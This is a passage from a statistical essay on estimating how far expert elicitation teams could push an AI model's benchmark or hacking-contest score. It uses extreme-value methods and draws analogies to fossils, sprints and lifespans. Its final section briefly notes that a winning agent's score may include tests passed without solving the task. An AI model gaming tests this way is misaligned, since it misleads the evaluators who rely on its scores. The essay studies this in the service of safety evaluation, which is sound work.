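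In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues found that larger models were easier to tune. The share of random settings that came close to the best result rose from 7.9% for models with 4 million parameters to 28.1% for models with 134 million, and the effective number of hyperparameters fell to one. By their calculation, 100 runs with two effective hyperparameters get as close to the best result as 14 runs with one or 858 with three. If elicitation worked the same way, stronger models would lose less performance from a mediocre scaffold. Yao and colleagues' results fit this, but those of *PolyWorkBench* do not.

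In a harder case from the 2026 experiments, the researchers compared two versions of the transformer, the network design behind most language models, that differ only in where they place the normalisation layers. At 134 million parameters, they fitted the quadratic pattern to the best 50% of fully trained runs for one version but to only the best 10% for the other. The second version's scores also formed a large cluster around a clearly worse value. Seven random draws would all miss the top 10% about 48% of the time, and several of them could fall in that cluster with closely matching scores.

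### How far teams resemble random searchers

Competent teams search a smaller space than they would by picking setups at random, because they know which designs have worked before and avoid hopeless ones. Lourie and colleagues advise that narrower search bounds speed up progress, but only if they still contain the best settings. If every team stays within conventional designs and the best design is unconventional, the formula gives the distance to the best conventional design, and the rest of the gap is part of the shared shortfall. Palisade's agents in Cyber Apocalypse were similarly limited, because better prompts could not have made up for the limits of their software.

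Teams also try many setups and report only the best. If each of n teams tries m independent setups, the panel's best score is the best of nm draws. The value of α stays the same, but the expected shortfall is multiplied by roughly m^(−1/α). With α = 5 and seven teams, the expected shortfall is 28% of the original width if each team tries 50 setups, compared with 61% if each tries only one. In this model, a single team that tried 350 setups would do as well as the whole panel, so several teams are better than one large team only if they search in different places. Effort also varies widely between teams, as it did in AI vs. Humans, so counting each team as one draw is crude.

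Learning makes the comparison even harder. If scores rise smoothly toward a single best setup, a team that reads its agent's failed attempts and fixes their causes can improve much faster than random search would. But if there are several local optima, a team that improves its setup step by step may get stuck at one near where it started. The teams' scores would then cluster around a few values instead of forming the smooth tail that α describes.

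General guarantees for searches that learn from earlier trials are too weak to help estimate the shortfall. In *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence*, Noonan and Zhigljavsky (2022) examine a common method that gradually replaces random exploration with guided search. Even with only three dimensions, this method needs about 10²³⁸ trials in the worst case for a 90% chance of getting reasonably close to the best point.

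Random search also does worse than the standard theory predicts when there are many design choices. Noonan and Zhigljavsky show that in ten or more dimensions, part of the region around the best point usually lies outside the permitted space, so the target is smaller than the theory assumes. They count a problem with d dimensions as low-dimensional only if the number of trials is at least 2^d and can be much larger. Seven single draws reach that minimum only if there are one or two design choices. Ten choices, which correspond to α = 5, would need more than a thousand trials. The last column of the table is therefore probably too optimistic if α = 5 comes from ten design choices.

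Differences in skill cause less error in the formula if the organiser picks teams at random from a large population, because F(x) then describes the mixture of strong and weak teams. But only strong teams can score near the ceiling. If one team in five can do so, a panel of seven has a 21% chance of including none of them. In a hand-picked panel, each team has its own distribution, and the probability that all of them score below x is the product F₁(x)F₂(x)…Fₙ(x). Adding a team that has no chance of beating the leader does not change the distribution of the best score.

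Finally, teams stop when they run out of money or time, even if they could still improve their scores. The developers of epam-ai-run, for example, would have had a much larger shortfall if they had stopped after their first SWE-bench submission. Some teams may also stop once they beat the published record. Their scores would then cluster just above the old record, which could look like a ceiling.

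The tuning experiments therefore do not determine α for elicitation teams. They varied a short list of settings chosen in advance, and only one or two dimensions mattered. Adjusting a finished scaffold is a similar task, so an α between ½ and 1 is plausible for it. Designing a scaffold from scratch is much more open-ended, and an α of 2 or even 5 is hard to rule out. For seven teams and a width of 40 points, the expected shortfall is about 1 point if α is ½ and more than 24 points if α is 5.

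## Estimating the ceiling from the best score, the worst score and the gaps

An analyst who has only a panel's scores must estimate the reachable ceiling from them. The width is also unknown, so the analyst has to set the scale from the gaps between the scores. Geologists and ecologists face the same problem when they use past records to estimate the largest earthquake a region can produce or when a species died out. Their simplest formulas add a correction to the most extreme observation and need as few as two observations. Applied to elicitation teams, these formulas estimate only the reachable ceiling and miss any shortfall that all the teams share.

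### The range estimator

Suppose n teams' scores are uniformly distributed between a lower limit L and the reachable ceiling R, which is the case α = 1. The scores then divide the width, w, into n + 1 gaps of equal expected size. One gap lies above the best score and another below the worst. The other n − 1 gaps add up to the range, so dividing the range by n − 1 gives the average visible gap, which has the same expected size as the hidden gap at the top. The estimate is therefore

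R ≈ best + (best − worst)/(n − 1).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over many panels. Strauss and Sadler (1989), in *Classical Confidence Intervals and Bayesian Probability Estimates*, derive it for the first and last appearances of fossil species, and note that no other unbiased estimator has a smaller variance. Its standard deviation is

w × √(n / ((n − 1)(n + 1)(n + 2))),

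or 21% of the width for four teams and 13% for seven. If the width is 40 points, the estimate from seven teams is typically off by about 5 points.

Allied statisticians used similar reasoning in the Second World War to estimate German tank production from the serial numbers of captured and destroyed tanks. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, compare the results with German records. For August 1942, the statisticians estimated 327 tanks, the estimate from intelligence reports was 1,550, and the true figure was 342. The method worked because the serial numbers were consecutive, a regularity that team scores lack.

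The two invented panels both had a best score of 63. The formula estimates a ceiling of 63.5 for the tight panel and about 71 for the wide one. The tight panel's estimate is the same whether its true ceiling is 64 or 90.

### The gap between the best two teams

In 1964, Robson and Whitlock proposed an estimator that uses only the top two scores:

R ≈ best + (best − second best).

This estimate is also unbiased when scores are uniformly distributed, because the gap between the best two teams' scores has the same expected size as the unknown gap between the best score and the ceiling. It doesn't require the worst score or the number of observations, which *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* notes as an advantage for sightings of rare species. For elicitation panels, this means there is no need to decide whether three agents from one team count as three entries or one.

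The general form follows from the power law for near-ceiling scores. Suppose the second-best team falls short of R by t. The best team's shortfall must be smaller than t, and the chance that it is at most s is (s/t)^α. Its average is therefore tα/(α + 1). The rest of t, which averages t/(α + 1), is the visible gap between the two teams. The hidden shortfall is thus α times the visible gap on average, which gives

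R ≈ best + α × (best − second best).

The wide panel's leader is 11 points ahead, so the estimate is 74 if α is 1, 85 if α is 2 and an impossible 118 if α is 5. A big lead counts as evidence of more headroom because it suggests scores near the top are sparse.

Removing the bias introduces a large random error, as Kijko and Singh (2011) warn in *Statistical Tools for Maximum Possible Earthquake Magnitude Estimation*. Under the power law, the estimator's mean squared error exactly equals that of the uncorrected best score for any α. Kijko and Singh also describe the statistician Cooke's version, which adds only half the correction. It is still too low on average, but its mean squared error is a quarter smaller when α = 1.

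Changing a single data point can greatly change an estimate that relies on the top gap. For example, *Retreat and extinction of the Late Pleistocene cave bear* estimates the extinction date from about 200 dated remains. One bone had two different laboratory dates, and the researchers ran the analysis with each. A method that builds on Robson and Whitlock's put the latest plausible extinction date at about 25,500 years ago with one laboratory date and 9,500 with the other. Strauss and Sadler's range-based limit moved by less than 1,000 years.

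### Upper limits

For a safety evaluation, the highest plausible ceiling matters more than the best single estimate. In the uniform case, the best team's shortfall is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and t, the second-best team's shortfall, so it is at most 0.95t with 95% probability. The gap between the two teams' scores is then at least 0.05t, which means the best team's shortfall is at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times the gap. The 95% upper limit on the ceiling is therefore the best score plus 19 times the gap.

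For other values of α, the shortfall stays below 0.95^(1/α) × t with a probability of 95%, and the multiplier becomes

1 / (0.95^(−1/α) − 1).

Beirlant, Kijko and colleagues (2017) give an equivalent formula in *Estimating the maximum possible earthquake magnitude using extreme value methodology*, and credit it to Cooke. The formula does not include the number of teams, so a larger panel lowers the limit only if it brings the top two scores closer together.

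The range gives a different limit. Given the worst score, the other n − 1 scores are uniform between it and R. They all fall in the lowest 1/(1 + a) of that distance with probability (1 + a)^−(n − 1), and only then does R exceed the best score by more than a times the range. Setting this probability to 5% gives

a = 0.05^(−1/(n − 1)) − 1.

Strauss and Sadler's values for a are 19 for two teams, 3.5 for three, 1.7 for four, 0.65 for seven and 0.39 for ten. With seven teams and a range of 20 points, the limit would be only 13 points (0.65 × 20) above the best score.

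That precision depends on the scores being uniform over the whole width. Solow (2003), in *Estimation of stratigraphic ranges when fossil finds are not randomly distributed*, warns that if finds thin out towards the end of a species' range, such limits can hold far less often than their stated confidence. Scores thin out in the same way when α is above 1. The table shows the correct multipliers for the top gap, and how often each limit would really hold if an analyst assumed uniform scores:

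| | α = ½ | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple of the top gap to add for the estimate | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Multiple of the top gap to add for the 95% limit | 9.3 | 19 | 38 | 97 |
| How often best + 19 × top gap holds | 97% | 95% | 90% | 77% |
| How often best + 0.65 × range holds, seven teams | over 99% | 95% | 63% | 5% |

The range-based limit is almost worthless when α is 5, because most teams then score far below the ceiling and close to each other. The top-gap limit works better, but it is usually too high to be useful. With a best score of 63%, the limit is below 100% only if the second-best team is less than 2 points behind, and when α is 5, that gap must be less than 0.4 points.

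Gaps small enough to give a useful limit are hard to distinguish from luck. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a lead between neighbouring submissions had to be about 3 points to be statistically significant, and 19 times that is 57 points. A gap large enough to trust therefore usually puts the limit above 100%, and the test's maximum is then the only upper limit the analyst can defend. Noise can also reverse the direction of the correction. *Estimation of convex supports from noisy measurements* (2018) proves that with normally distributed noise and a large sample, the highest observation tends to overshoot the true limit, so an estimator has to subtract from it.

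Even a long record leaves the estimate uncertain. Beirlant and colleagues used 250 recorded earthquakes of magnitude 1.5 or more to estimate the strongest earthquake that gas extraction could cause in the Dutch province of Groningen. The largest recorded, in 2012, had a magnitude of 3.6, above the maximum of 3.3 that the Dutch meteorological institute had estimated in 1995. Robson and Whitlock's formula gave a maximum of 3.70, and the 90% upper limit from the top gap was 4.50.

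### The two hacking contests

The estimates below for Palisade's two contests apply to the entrants' mix of agents and models and not to any single model. They use Petrov and Volkov's counts of challenges solved and treat each agent as a separate team:

| | AI vs. Humans (of 20) | Cyber Apocalypse (of 62) |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 19, 19, 19, 19, 18, 14, 14 | 20, 5, 3, 2 |
| Estimate from the range | 19.8 | 26 |
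| Estimate from the top gap, α = 1 | 19 | 35 |
| Estimate from the top gap, α = 2 | 19 | 50 |
| 95% limit from the range | 22.2 | 50.9 |
| 95% limit from the top gap, α = 1 | 19 | 305 |

In Cyber Apocalypse, the range is 18. Dividing it by 3 puts the estimated ceiling 6 challenges above the best score, while the top gap puts it 15 above. If α is 2.8 or more, the top-gap estimate exceeds the maximum score of 62, so an analyst can't rule out a perfect score without ruling out those values of α.

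The range-based limit of 51 is much tighter than 305 only because it counts Palisade's three agents as three independent teams. If each team counts once, with its best agent, only the scores 20 and 5 remain. With two teams, the range and the top gap are the same number, so both methods give an estimate of 35 and a limit of 305.

The estimates also build on CAI's shortened three-hour run, so they say little about what the agents could have solved in the full contest.

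### Ties and whole-number scores

The formulas assume continuous scores, which never tie. In AI vs. Humans, four agents tied at 19, so the gap between the top two scores is zero, as is any multiple of it. The 95% and 99.9% limits are therefore both 19, but this apparent certainty is an artefact of the scoring.

On a 20-challenge test, the smallest nonzero gap is one challenge, or 5 percentage points. The 95% limit from the top gap is therefore either equal to the best score or at least 19 challenges above it, which is beyond the end of the test for any best score above 1. Even on a 100-task test, any nonzero top gap puts the limit at least 19 percentage points above the best score.

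Beirlant and colleagues had a similar problem because the Groningen catalogue rounds magnitudes to one decimal place. They broke the ties by adding a small random number, between −0.05 and 0.05, to every magnitude that occurred more than once. Adding equivalent noise, between −0.5 and 0.5, to the four scores of 19 would spread them between 18.5 and 19.5. The top-gap estimate would then average 19.5, the top of that range, and the 95% limit would average about 23. This method makes sense for rounded measurements of a continuous quantity, but here the estimate would rest entirely on invented differences.

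In this contest, the four scores also tied because the next challenge was much harder. Neither the uniform distribution nor the power law describes scores that cluster just below a hard challenge. The range estimate of 19.8 looks more sensible than 19, but the extra 0.8 comes from the two agents that scored 14, and their scores are not evidence of whether the last challenge was within reach.

Tied scores do not necessarily reflect a shared barrier. The top two submissions to SWE-bench Verified each solved 396 tasks, so the top-gap estimate is 396, but together they solved 414 different tasks.

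The fact that scores are whole numbers matters less for the range estimator. Clark and colleagues derive a version for serial numbers with an unknown minimum, and the same counting argument lowers the estimated upper limit by 1, from 26 to 25 for Cyber Apocalypse. That correction assumes that no two values are the same, which is true of tank serial numbers, but teams can tie. Allowing for ties reduces the correction to about half a challenge, which is negligible beside the other uncertainties.

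### What the worst score contributes

The worst team's score helps to estimate a model's upper limit, just as the oldest fossil find helps to date an extinction. Strauss and Sadler, writing about fossils, argue that there is no sensible way to set the scale without the far end of the range. In a panel of teams, the worst score shows how much difference elicitation makes, and the number of teams shows how finely their scores divide that difference.

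This works only if weak and strong teams come from the same population. Suppose a novice team joins the tight panel of 61, 62, 62, 63 and 63 and scores 20. The range estimate rises from 63.5 to 71.6, and the 95% limit from 65 to 98, even though the model and the five competent teams haven't changed. The top-gap estimate stays at 63, but it would be just as vulnerable if the second-best score came from the novice team.

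A mismatched scaffold can have the same effect. For Qwen3.8-27B in the Harness-Bench experiment, the range estimator would add 6.5 points to the best score when all seven scaffolds are included, but only 1.7 when the two that caused most of the range are excluded.

Weak entries do not always raise the estimate, though. A new lowest score raises it only if its distance below the previous lowest is greater than the average gap among the existing scores. Otherwise the larger number of teams outweighs the wider range. The two contests illustrate both directions:

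| Scores kept | Estimate from the range | 95% limit from the range |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber Apocalypse: 20, 5, 3, 2 | 26 | 51 |
| Without the 2 | 28.5 | 79 |
| Without the 2 and the 3 | 35 | 305 |
| AI vs. Humans: all seven agents | 19.8 | 22.2 |
| Without the two 14s | 19.25 | 20.1 |
| Without the 14s and the 18 | 19 | 19 |

Removing weak agents lowers the estimate in AI vs. Humans but raises it in Cyber Apocalypse, because the weak agents' scores there were so close together that they added to the count without widening the range much. An analyst can therefore move the Cyber Apocalypse estimate by 9 challenges, and its upper limit by about 250, by choosing which entries to keep.

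Choosing after seeing the scores also introduces a bias when the uniform assumption is true. Suppose an analyst drops the lowest of five scores whenever this reduces the estimate. The correction added to the best score is then about a tenth too small on average. With uniform scores, a rule fixed in advance does not have this problem. The analyst can decide beforehand to use only the top m scores, for example, and the estimate

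R ≈ best + (best − m-th best)/(m − 1)

remains unbiased. It becomes Robson and Whitlock's estimator when m = 2 and the range estimator when m = n. A small m reduces the influence of novices but increases the random error.

A documented fault is a better reason to exclude an entry than a low score. Palisade's software was not designed for external machines, so its agents in Cyber Apocalypse were effectively tested on about 21 challenges instead of 62. An organiser could have excluded them for that reason before seeing any results. But that would leave only CAI's score of 20, and a single score has no spread from which to estimate a ceiling.

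## Extreme-value methods and the number of teams they need

The formulas for small panels require the analyst to assume a value of α. With many more scores, the analyst can estimate α and the reachable ceiling together. This is a standard problem in extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest and smallest values in a sample. The methods are difficult to use here because they need so many scores.

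### Three limiting forms

Averages of large samples follow roughly the same bell curve whatever distribution the data come from, a result known as the central limit theorem. Gruffaz, Fawad and Nevalainen (2026), in *Extreme Binary Classification*, describe extreme-value theory as its counterpart for maxima. Take the best of n scores, subtract one number and divide by another, both chosen to suit n. If the distribution of the result settles down as n grows, then with suitable scaling it approaches

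G(x) = exp(−(1 + γx)^(−1/γ)).

The index γ (gamma) determines which of three forms this takes:

- If γ is positive (the Fréchet form), there is no upper limit, and a few scores may lie far above the rest.
- If γ is zero (the Gumbel form), there is usually no upper limit. The normal distribution belongs here. But Fraga Alves and Neves, in *Estimation of the Finite Right Endpoint in the Gumbel Domain*, give examples that do have a limit.
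- If γ is negative (the Weibull form), there is always a finite upper limit.

The power law for near-ceiling scores belongs to the Weibull form, with γ = −1/α. An α of 1, 2 or 5 gives a γ of −1, −0.5 or −0.2, respectively.

A panel has only one best score, so analysts usually work with all the scores above a high threshold, u. A second theorem states that the amounts by which these scores exceed u approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution:

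P(excess > y) = (1 + γy/σ)^(−1/γ),

where σ sets the scale. If γ is negative, this probability reaches zero at y = σ/|γ|, so the upper limit is R = u + σ/|γ|. The expression then simplifies to (1 − y/(R − u))^α, which is the same power law as before, with the distance from u to R as the width. The power law is therefore what one should expect close to most finite limits, though the theorem does not specify how close.

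### From ranked scores to an estimated limit

The moment estimator gets γ from two averages of the excesses. There are several versions. The one below, which Fraga Alves, Neves and Rosário (2017), in *A general estimator for the right endpoint*, include in their comparison of methods, is easy to follow by hand. Take the invented wide panel, with scores of 30, 38, 45, 52 and 63:

1. Use the lowest score as the threshold, so u = 30. The k = 4 excesses are 8, 15, 22 and 33.
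2. Calculate their mean, N₁ = 19.5, and the mean of their squares, N₂ = 465.5.
3. Estimate the index as γ = 1 − ½ / (1 − N₁²/N₂) = −1.73.
4. Estimate the scale as σ = N₁(1 − γ) = 53.2.
5. Estimate the limit as R = u − σ/γ = 30 + 30.8 = 60.8.

The ratio N₁²/N₂ measures the shape of the tail. If scores thin out towards the top, a few large excesses raise the mean square more than they raise the squared mean, so the ratio falls and γ rises towards zero.

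In this example, the estimated limit is lower than the panel's best score of 63, so it must be wrong. Fraga Alves and Neves warn that the usual estimators can produce such results. Henriques-Rodrigues, Gomes and Pestana (2011), in *Statistics of Extremes in Athletics*, substitute the best observed value when this happens, but still call the behaviour of such estimates "quite erratic".

The last step is an interval. For independent scores from one distribution, the variance formula that Einmahl and He (2025), in *Accurate Estimates of Ultimate 100-Meter Records*, give for a closely related version simplifies to

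standard error of the limit = s(γ) × (R − u) / (|γ|√k),

where

s(γ)² = (1 − γ)²(1 − 3γ + 4γ²) / ((1 − 2γ)(1 − 3γ)(1 − 4γ)).

The 95% upper limit is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors. This is a large-sample approximation, so it would mean little for a panel of five teams.

### The limit of the 100-metre sprint

Einmahl and He applied the method to 25,244 times run by 5,618 men between 1991 and 2023. They converted the times to speeds, so that higher values are better. From the fastest 5%, about 1,260 speeds, they estimated a γ of about −0.20, which corresponds to an α of 5. The estimated limit was 37.72 km/h, or 9.54 seconds.

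If α is 5, the number of runs within a distance t of the limit grows as t⁵, so the shortfall of the run ranked r grows as r^(1/5). Plotting speed against r^(1/5) should therefore give a straight line that reaches the limit at rank zero. The fastest runs follow such a line closely, which supports this fit.

The estimate still depends on the threshold. Einmahl and He therefore repeated the calculation with thresholds from the top 3% to the top 7% and took the medians. Their final estimate is 9.56 seconds, with a 95% bound of 9.49, compared with Usain Bolt's 2009 record of 9.58.

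Athletes differ in ability, and repeated times from the same men show by how much. Each man contributed up to five annual bests, which the model treats as independent draws from his own distribution, with its own limit. The ultimate record is the best of these individual limits. If a man had one time among the fastest 1,000, the estimated chance that another of his times was also among them was 63%, compared with about 4% if all the men had been equally fast.

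These differences between athletes make the estimate more precise. When the same strong athletes consistently fill the top ranks, the number of fast times varies less from sample to sample than it would if every athlete were equally likely to run one. Einmahl and He found that accounting for this reduced the variance by about 35%, which narrows the interval by about a fifth.

Elicitation teams could similarly submit several agents each, but the agents would have to be separate attempts at the problem. If a team reran one unchanged agent five times, the scores would differ mostly by luck, which inflates the highest scores.

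Earlier estimates provide a partial check. Einmahl and the econometrician Jan Magnus first applied the method in *Records in Athletics through Extreme-Value Theory* (2006), a draft of a study published in 2008. According to Tilburg University, the draft's estimate of the limit was 9.29 seconds, using only the personal bests of 970 men. Einmahl and Sander Smeets updated the estimate in *Ultimate 100m World Records Through Extreme-Value Theory*, using personal bests up to June 2008. Science 2.0's *How Fast Can A Human Run The 100 Meter Sprint* gives their results.

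| Study | Record at the time | Estimated limit | 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einmahl and Magnus, 2006 draft | 9.77 | 9.29 | – |
| Einmahl and Smeets | 9.69 | 9.51 | 9.21 |
| Einmahl and He, 2025 | 9.58 | 9.56 | 9.49 |

Bolt's 9.58 did not break either of the earlier limits, and both studies had correctly indicated that the then-current record could fall. But the estimated limit changed by 0.27 seconds between the first study and the last, while the record improved by only 0.19. A limit may also remain unbroken because it is faster than anyone can run.

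The women's data provide another small test. The fastest time in the data is 10.54 seconds, and the estimated limit is 10.34. Florence Griffith Joyner's record of 10.49, set in 1988 before the data begin, falls between the two, so the method correctly allowed for a faster time than any in the data.

These limits apply only to current conditions. Einmahl and Magnus define theirs as what is possible with today's knowledge, equipment and drug rules, so it corresponds to a reachable ceiling.

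### Ten, fifty and 500 teams

The variance formula shows how many teams a similar analysis would need. The table assumes that the threshold is 40 points below the reachable ceiling and that every team scores above it. It gives the number of points between the estimated ceiling and its 95% upper limit:

| Teams above the threshold | α = 1 | α = 2 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 | 30 | 82 |
| 50 | 7 | 13 | 37 |
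| 500 | 2 | 4 | 12 |

With ten teams and an α of 5, the upper limit would be far above 100% for any plausible estimate. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 90 teams if α is 1, about 360 if α is 2 and about 2,700 if α is 5. Even a data set as good as the men's sprint times, with 1,260 top values and reduced variance, would leave a margin of about 6 points if α is 5. The largest panel described so far, the 134 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, used many different models.

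These numbers include only the teams whose scores follow the power law. In the tuning experiments by Lourie and colleagues, the best 34% to 57% of runs followed it. If elicitation is similar, 50 usable scores would require 90 to 150 teams. With Einmahl and He's 5% threshold, they would require 1,000 teams.

A lower threshold would include more scores, but they might not follow the same distribution as the highest ones. Hall's *On Estimating the Endpoint of a Distribution* (1982) showed that estimators that use more of the top values as the sample grows outperform those that use a small, fixed number. But using too many values introduces bias, and using too few leaves a large random error.

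Fraga Alves and colleagues measured this trade-off in simulations with samples of 1,000. Their fitted limits were very unstable when they used fewer than about 100 of the top values. When γ was −0.2, the limits stayed unstable until they used about 300.

The same researchers analysed the ages at death of 1,272 women who had lived to at least 110. The oldest, Jeanne Calment, died at 122. They fitted the generalized Pareto distribution by maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the data most probable:

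| Threshold age | Women above it | Estimated limit, in years |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1,272 | 135 |
| 111 | 639 | 131 |
| 112 | 338 | 142 |
| 113 | 164 | 191 |
| 114 | 82 | None |

With 82 women, the estimated γ was positive, which implies no limit on human lifespan. Eighty-two teams would be an extraordinarily large elicitation panel.

The index is just as uncertain. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues analysed six indoor athletics events, with between 205 and 380 men in each. For the 400 metres, the 95% interval for γ ran from −0.445 to −0.080, which corresponds to α between 2.2 and 12.5. For the 1,500 metres, two methods gave intervals that did not overlap, although the researchers later rejected the model used in one of them because it fitted the data badly.

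### When the best score is good enough

Fitting a limit is not always worthwhile. Fraga Alves and colleagues cite a textbook result that if γ is below −½ (α below 2), the sample maximum, here the best score, is about as good an estimate as the moment-based limit. For such α, the best score's shortfall shrinks as k^(−1/α), faster than the fitted limit's random error, which shrinks as k^(−1/2).

With 20 scores above the threshold and an α of 1, the best score falls short of the true limit by an average of 5% of the width, while the fitted limit has a standard error of 16%. When α is 5, the fitted limit is more accurate than the best score only with a lot of data. With 100 scores, the average shortfall is 37% of the width and the standard error is 40%. With 500 scores, the figures are 27% and 18%. An analyst with a small panel therefore gains little from the fitted limit when α is 1 and cannot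 use it when α is 5.

Fraga Alves and Neves proposed an alternative that avoids estimating γ. Their general endpoint estimator starts from the best score and adds a weighted average of gaps further down the ranking:

R ≈ best + Σ aᵢ × (score ranked k + 1 − score ranked k + 1 + i),

with i running from 0 to k − 1 and weights aᵢ = log((k + i + 1)/(k + i)) / log 2, which add up to 1. In the wide panel with k = 2, the third-best score is 45 and the fourth-best is 38. The weight on that gap is 0.415, so the estimate is 63 + 0.415 × 7, or 65.9.

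The general estimator's result is never below the best score, and in the simulations it varied much less than the fitted limits did when there were few top values. For the women's lifespans, it gave 122.9 years, compared with 128.3 from the moment estimator and 135.6 from maximum likelihood. Those two methods used roughly the 487 longest lives, while the general estimator used twice as many. The 95% upper limit based on the general estimator was 133.2 years, which is below the maximum likelihood estimate.

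The estimator is stable partly because it adds little when α is high. In large samples, their theorem implies that the addition averages about 44% of the width when α is 1, 20% when it is 2 and 7% when it is 5. But the best of 20 scores falls short by 5%, 19% and 50% respectively. With 20 scores above the threshold, the estimator is therefore about right when α is 2, much too high when α is 1 and much too low when α is 5. An estimate that is too low is the dangerous error in a safety evaluation, and it could look reliable because it barely changes from sample to sample.

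### Scores that cannot exceed 100%

Benchmark scores, unlike sprint speeds, have a known maximum. That maximum caps the estimate of a model's reachable ceiling but doesn't determine it, because one model might be able to reach 100% on a test where another can reach only 70%.

Even knowing that a limit exists may not keep a fit sensible. Junike and Oesting (2025), in *Accuracy estimation of neural networks by extreme value theory*, studied the errors of a neural network that prices financial contracts. The errors must have a finite maximum, yet they note that standard methods often estimate a γ that is not negative. They instead took the limit from the general endpoint estimator and then calculated γ from it. In the notation used here, their formula is

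α = k / Σ ln((R − u)/(R − xᵢ)),

where the xᵢ are the k scores above the threshold. This guarantees a finite limit, but the answer depends on the R that goes in. For the wide panel, α comes out at 2.9 if R is 100, 1.8 if it is 80 and 0.7 if it is 64. Each assumed ceiling comes with its own α, and five scores are too few to tell which pair is right.

Junike and Oesting had 100 test sets of 100,000 points each. Their estimates of how often large errors occur were accurate down to events with a probability of 0.01%, or about ten points per test set. For rarer events, which are the ones that matter for estimating headroom, the estimates became unreliable because the limit was uncertain.

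Flawed tasks can lower the highest possible score below 100%. If 5 of a test's 100 tasks have wrong answer keys, so correct solutions fail, a model that solves all the others scores 95%, and a best score of 93% leaves 2 points of headroom instead of 7. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 30 of the 500 tasks remained unsolved across all 134 submissions. Depending on how many of these are faulty, the highest possible score could be from about 94% to 100%. Inspecting these tasks would determine the maximum better than fitting a tail to the scores.

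Ties are also a bigger problem on a short test. Sprint times are recorded in steps of 0.01 seconds, so Einmahl and He could spread tied times evenly across the rounding interval. This fix is much cruder when the steps are large. The 40-point width in the example contains 200 steps on a 500-task benchmark, but only eight on a 20-challenge contest.

Some analysts avoid predicting impossible scores by using a logit transformation, which replaces a score p with ln(p/(1 − p)). A score of 50% becomes 0, and 100% becomes infinity. Fitting a normal distribution to the transformed scores then keeps every prediction below 100%. But the normal distribution has no upper limit, so this method assumes a ceiling of 100%, and the predicted best score approaches it as the number of teams grows.

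If teams typically score 60%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points, a normal distribution fitted to the transformed scores predicts a best score of about 67% for seven teams, 72% for 100 and 81% for a million. These predictions would be the same whether the reachable ceiling was 70% or 100%. An analyst could instead fit a distribution with a finite limit to the transformed scores, but would then have to estimate that limit, which was the original problem.

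### Forecasting from the ten highest probabilities

Extreme-value methods work better on AI models when the observations are single queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict failures that a small test would miss but would appear once a model had answered many more queries. For each query, they measured the probability that the model would respond with a particular unwanted behaviour, such as giving instructions for making a dangerous substance. They then used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest such probability among up to 90,000 queries.

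The method converts each probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). If the highest scores follow the Gumbel form, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls linearly as ψ rises. Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores and extrapolated it to the larger number of queries.

The tests on dangerous substances used several older Claude models, and the probabilities varied over many orders of magnitude. The extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were wrong by an average factor of about 50, compared with about 250 for a log-normal distribution fitted to all the queries. The log-normal forecasts were too low 72% of the time, and the extreme-value forecasts 34%. In multiple-choice tests of behaviour such as seeking power, the extreme-value forecasts had an average error of 0.05 on the probability scale, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method.

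This success does not carry over to estimating ceilings. The score ψ goes to infinity as p approaches 1, and the fitted line has no upper limit, so the method assumes that some query will eventually produce the behaviour almost every time. As with the logit, the ceiling is an assumption of the model and is not estimated from the data. The method forecasts the best result from a stated number of further queries, which is closer to predicting what the next hundred teams would achieve than what unlimited teams could.

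Queries are also far easier to sample than teams. In the dangerous-substance tests, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance from the same prompt, so they were independent draws from one fixed source. For most of the tests, the researchers could calculate p from the model's output probabilities, so p was free of the random variation in an agent's score. They could also check a forecast against the remaining queries. An elicitation team may need weeks to produce one score, usually knows what other teams have tried, and does not come from any well-defined population.

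Jones and colleagues found that their forecasts were sensitive to which queries happened to be in the test, because each forecast relied on only ten values. They did not study attackers who adapt their queries to the model's responses, as competent elicitation teams do.

A single team could imitate this approach by generating thousands of random variations of its prompts and scaffold, then fitting a tail to the resulting scores. That would supply enough observations, but the estimated limit would apply only to the kinds of variation the generator can produce.

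## When the highest score overstates what the model can do

All the estimates so far add something to the best score, which may already be too high. The team in first place has usually had some luck, and its score may also include answers that its agent copied or tests that the agent passed without solving the task.

### Luck in the winning score

Suppose ten teams have equally good setups and each runs its agent once. Their scores then differ only by noise, and the luckiest team comes first. If the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the teams' shared expected score by an average of

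σ × Eₙ,

where Eₙ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0.85 for three teams, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 1.87 for 20.

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured σ on SWE-bench Verified in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They paired three open-weight models with two scaffolds, used two randomness settings for each pair, and ran every configuration ten times. The standard deviation between identical runs was 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Scores varied even at the setting that should make a model's output deterministic.

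Ten runs of one agent are equivalent to ten teams of equal skill, so these data can test the formula. With one scaffold, the model Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The formula predicts a best run of 26.1%. The actual best was 26.4%, and the worst was 21.4%. An analyst who mistook the runs for ten teams would see a range of 5 points, and the range estimator would give a reachable ceiling of 27.0%, about 3 points too high.

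### Noise on a fixed set of tasks

Analysts often calculate σ from the binomial formula, √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the overall score and N is the number of tasks. For a score of 75% on 500 tasks, this gives 1.9 points. The actual noise between runs on the same tasks is almost always smaller.

To see why, let pᵢ be the chance that the agent solves task i. If the outcomes on different tasks are independent, their variances add up, and the variance of the score is

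σ² = (1/N²) × Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ).

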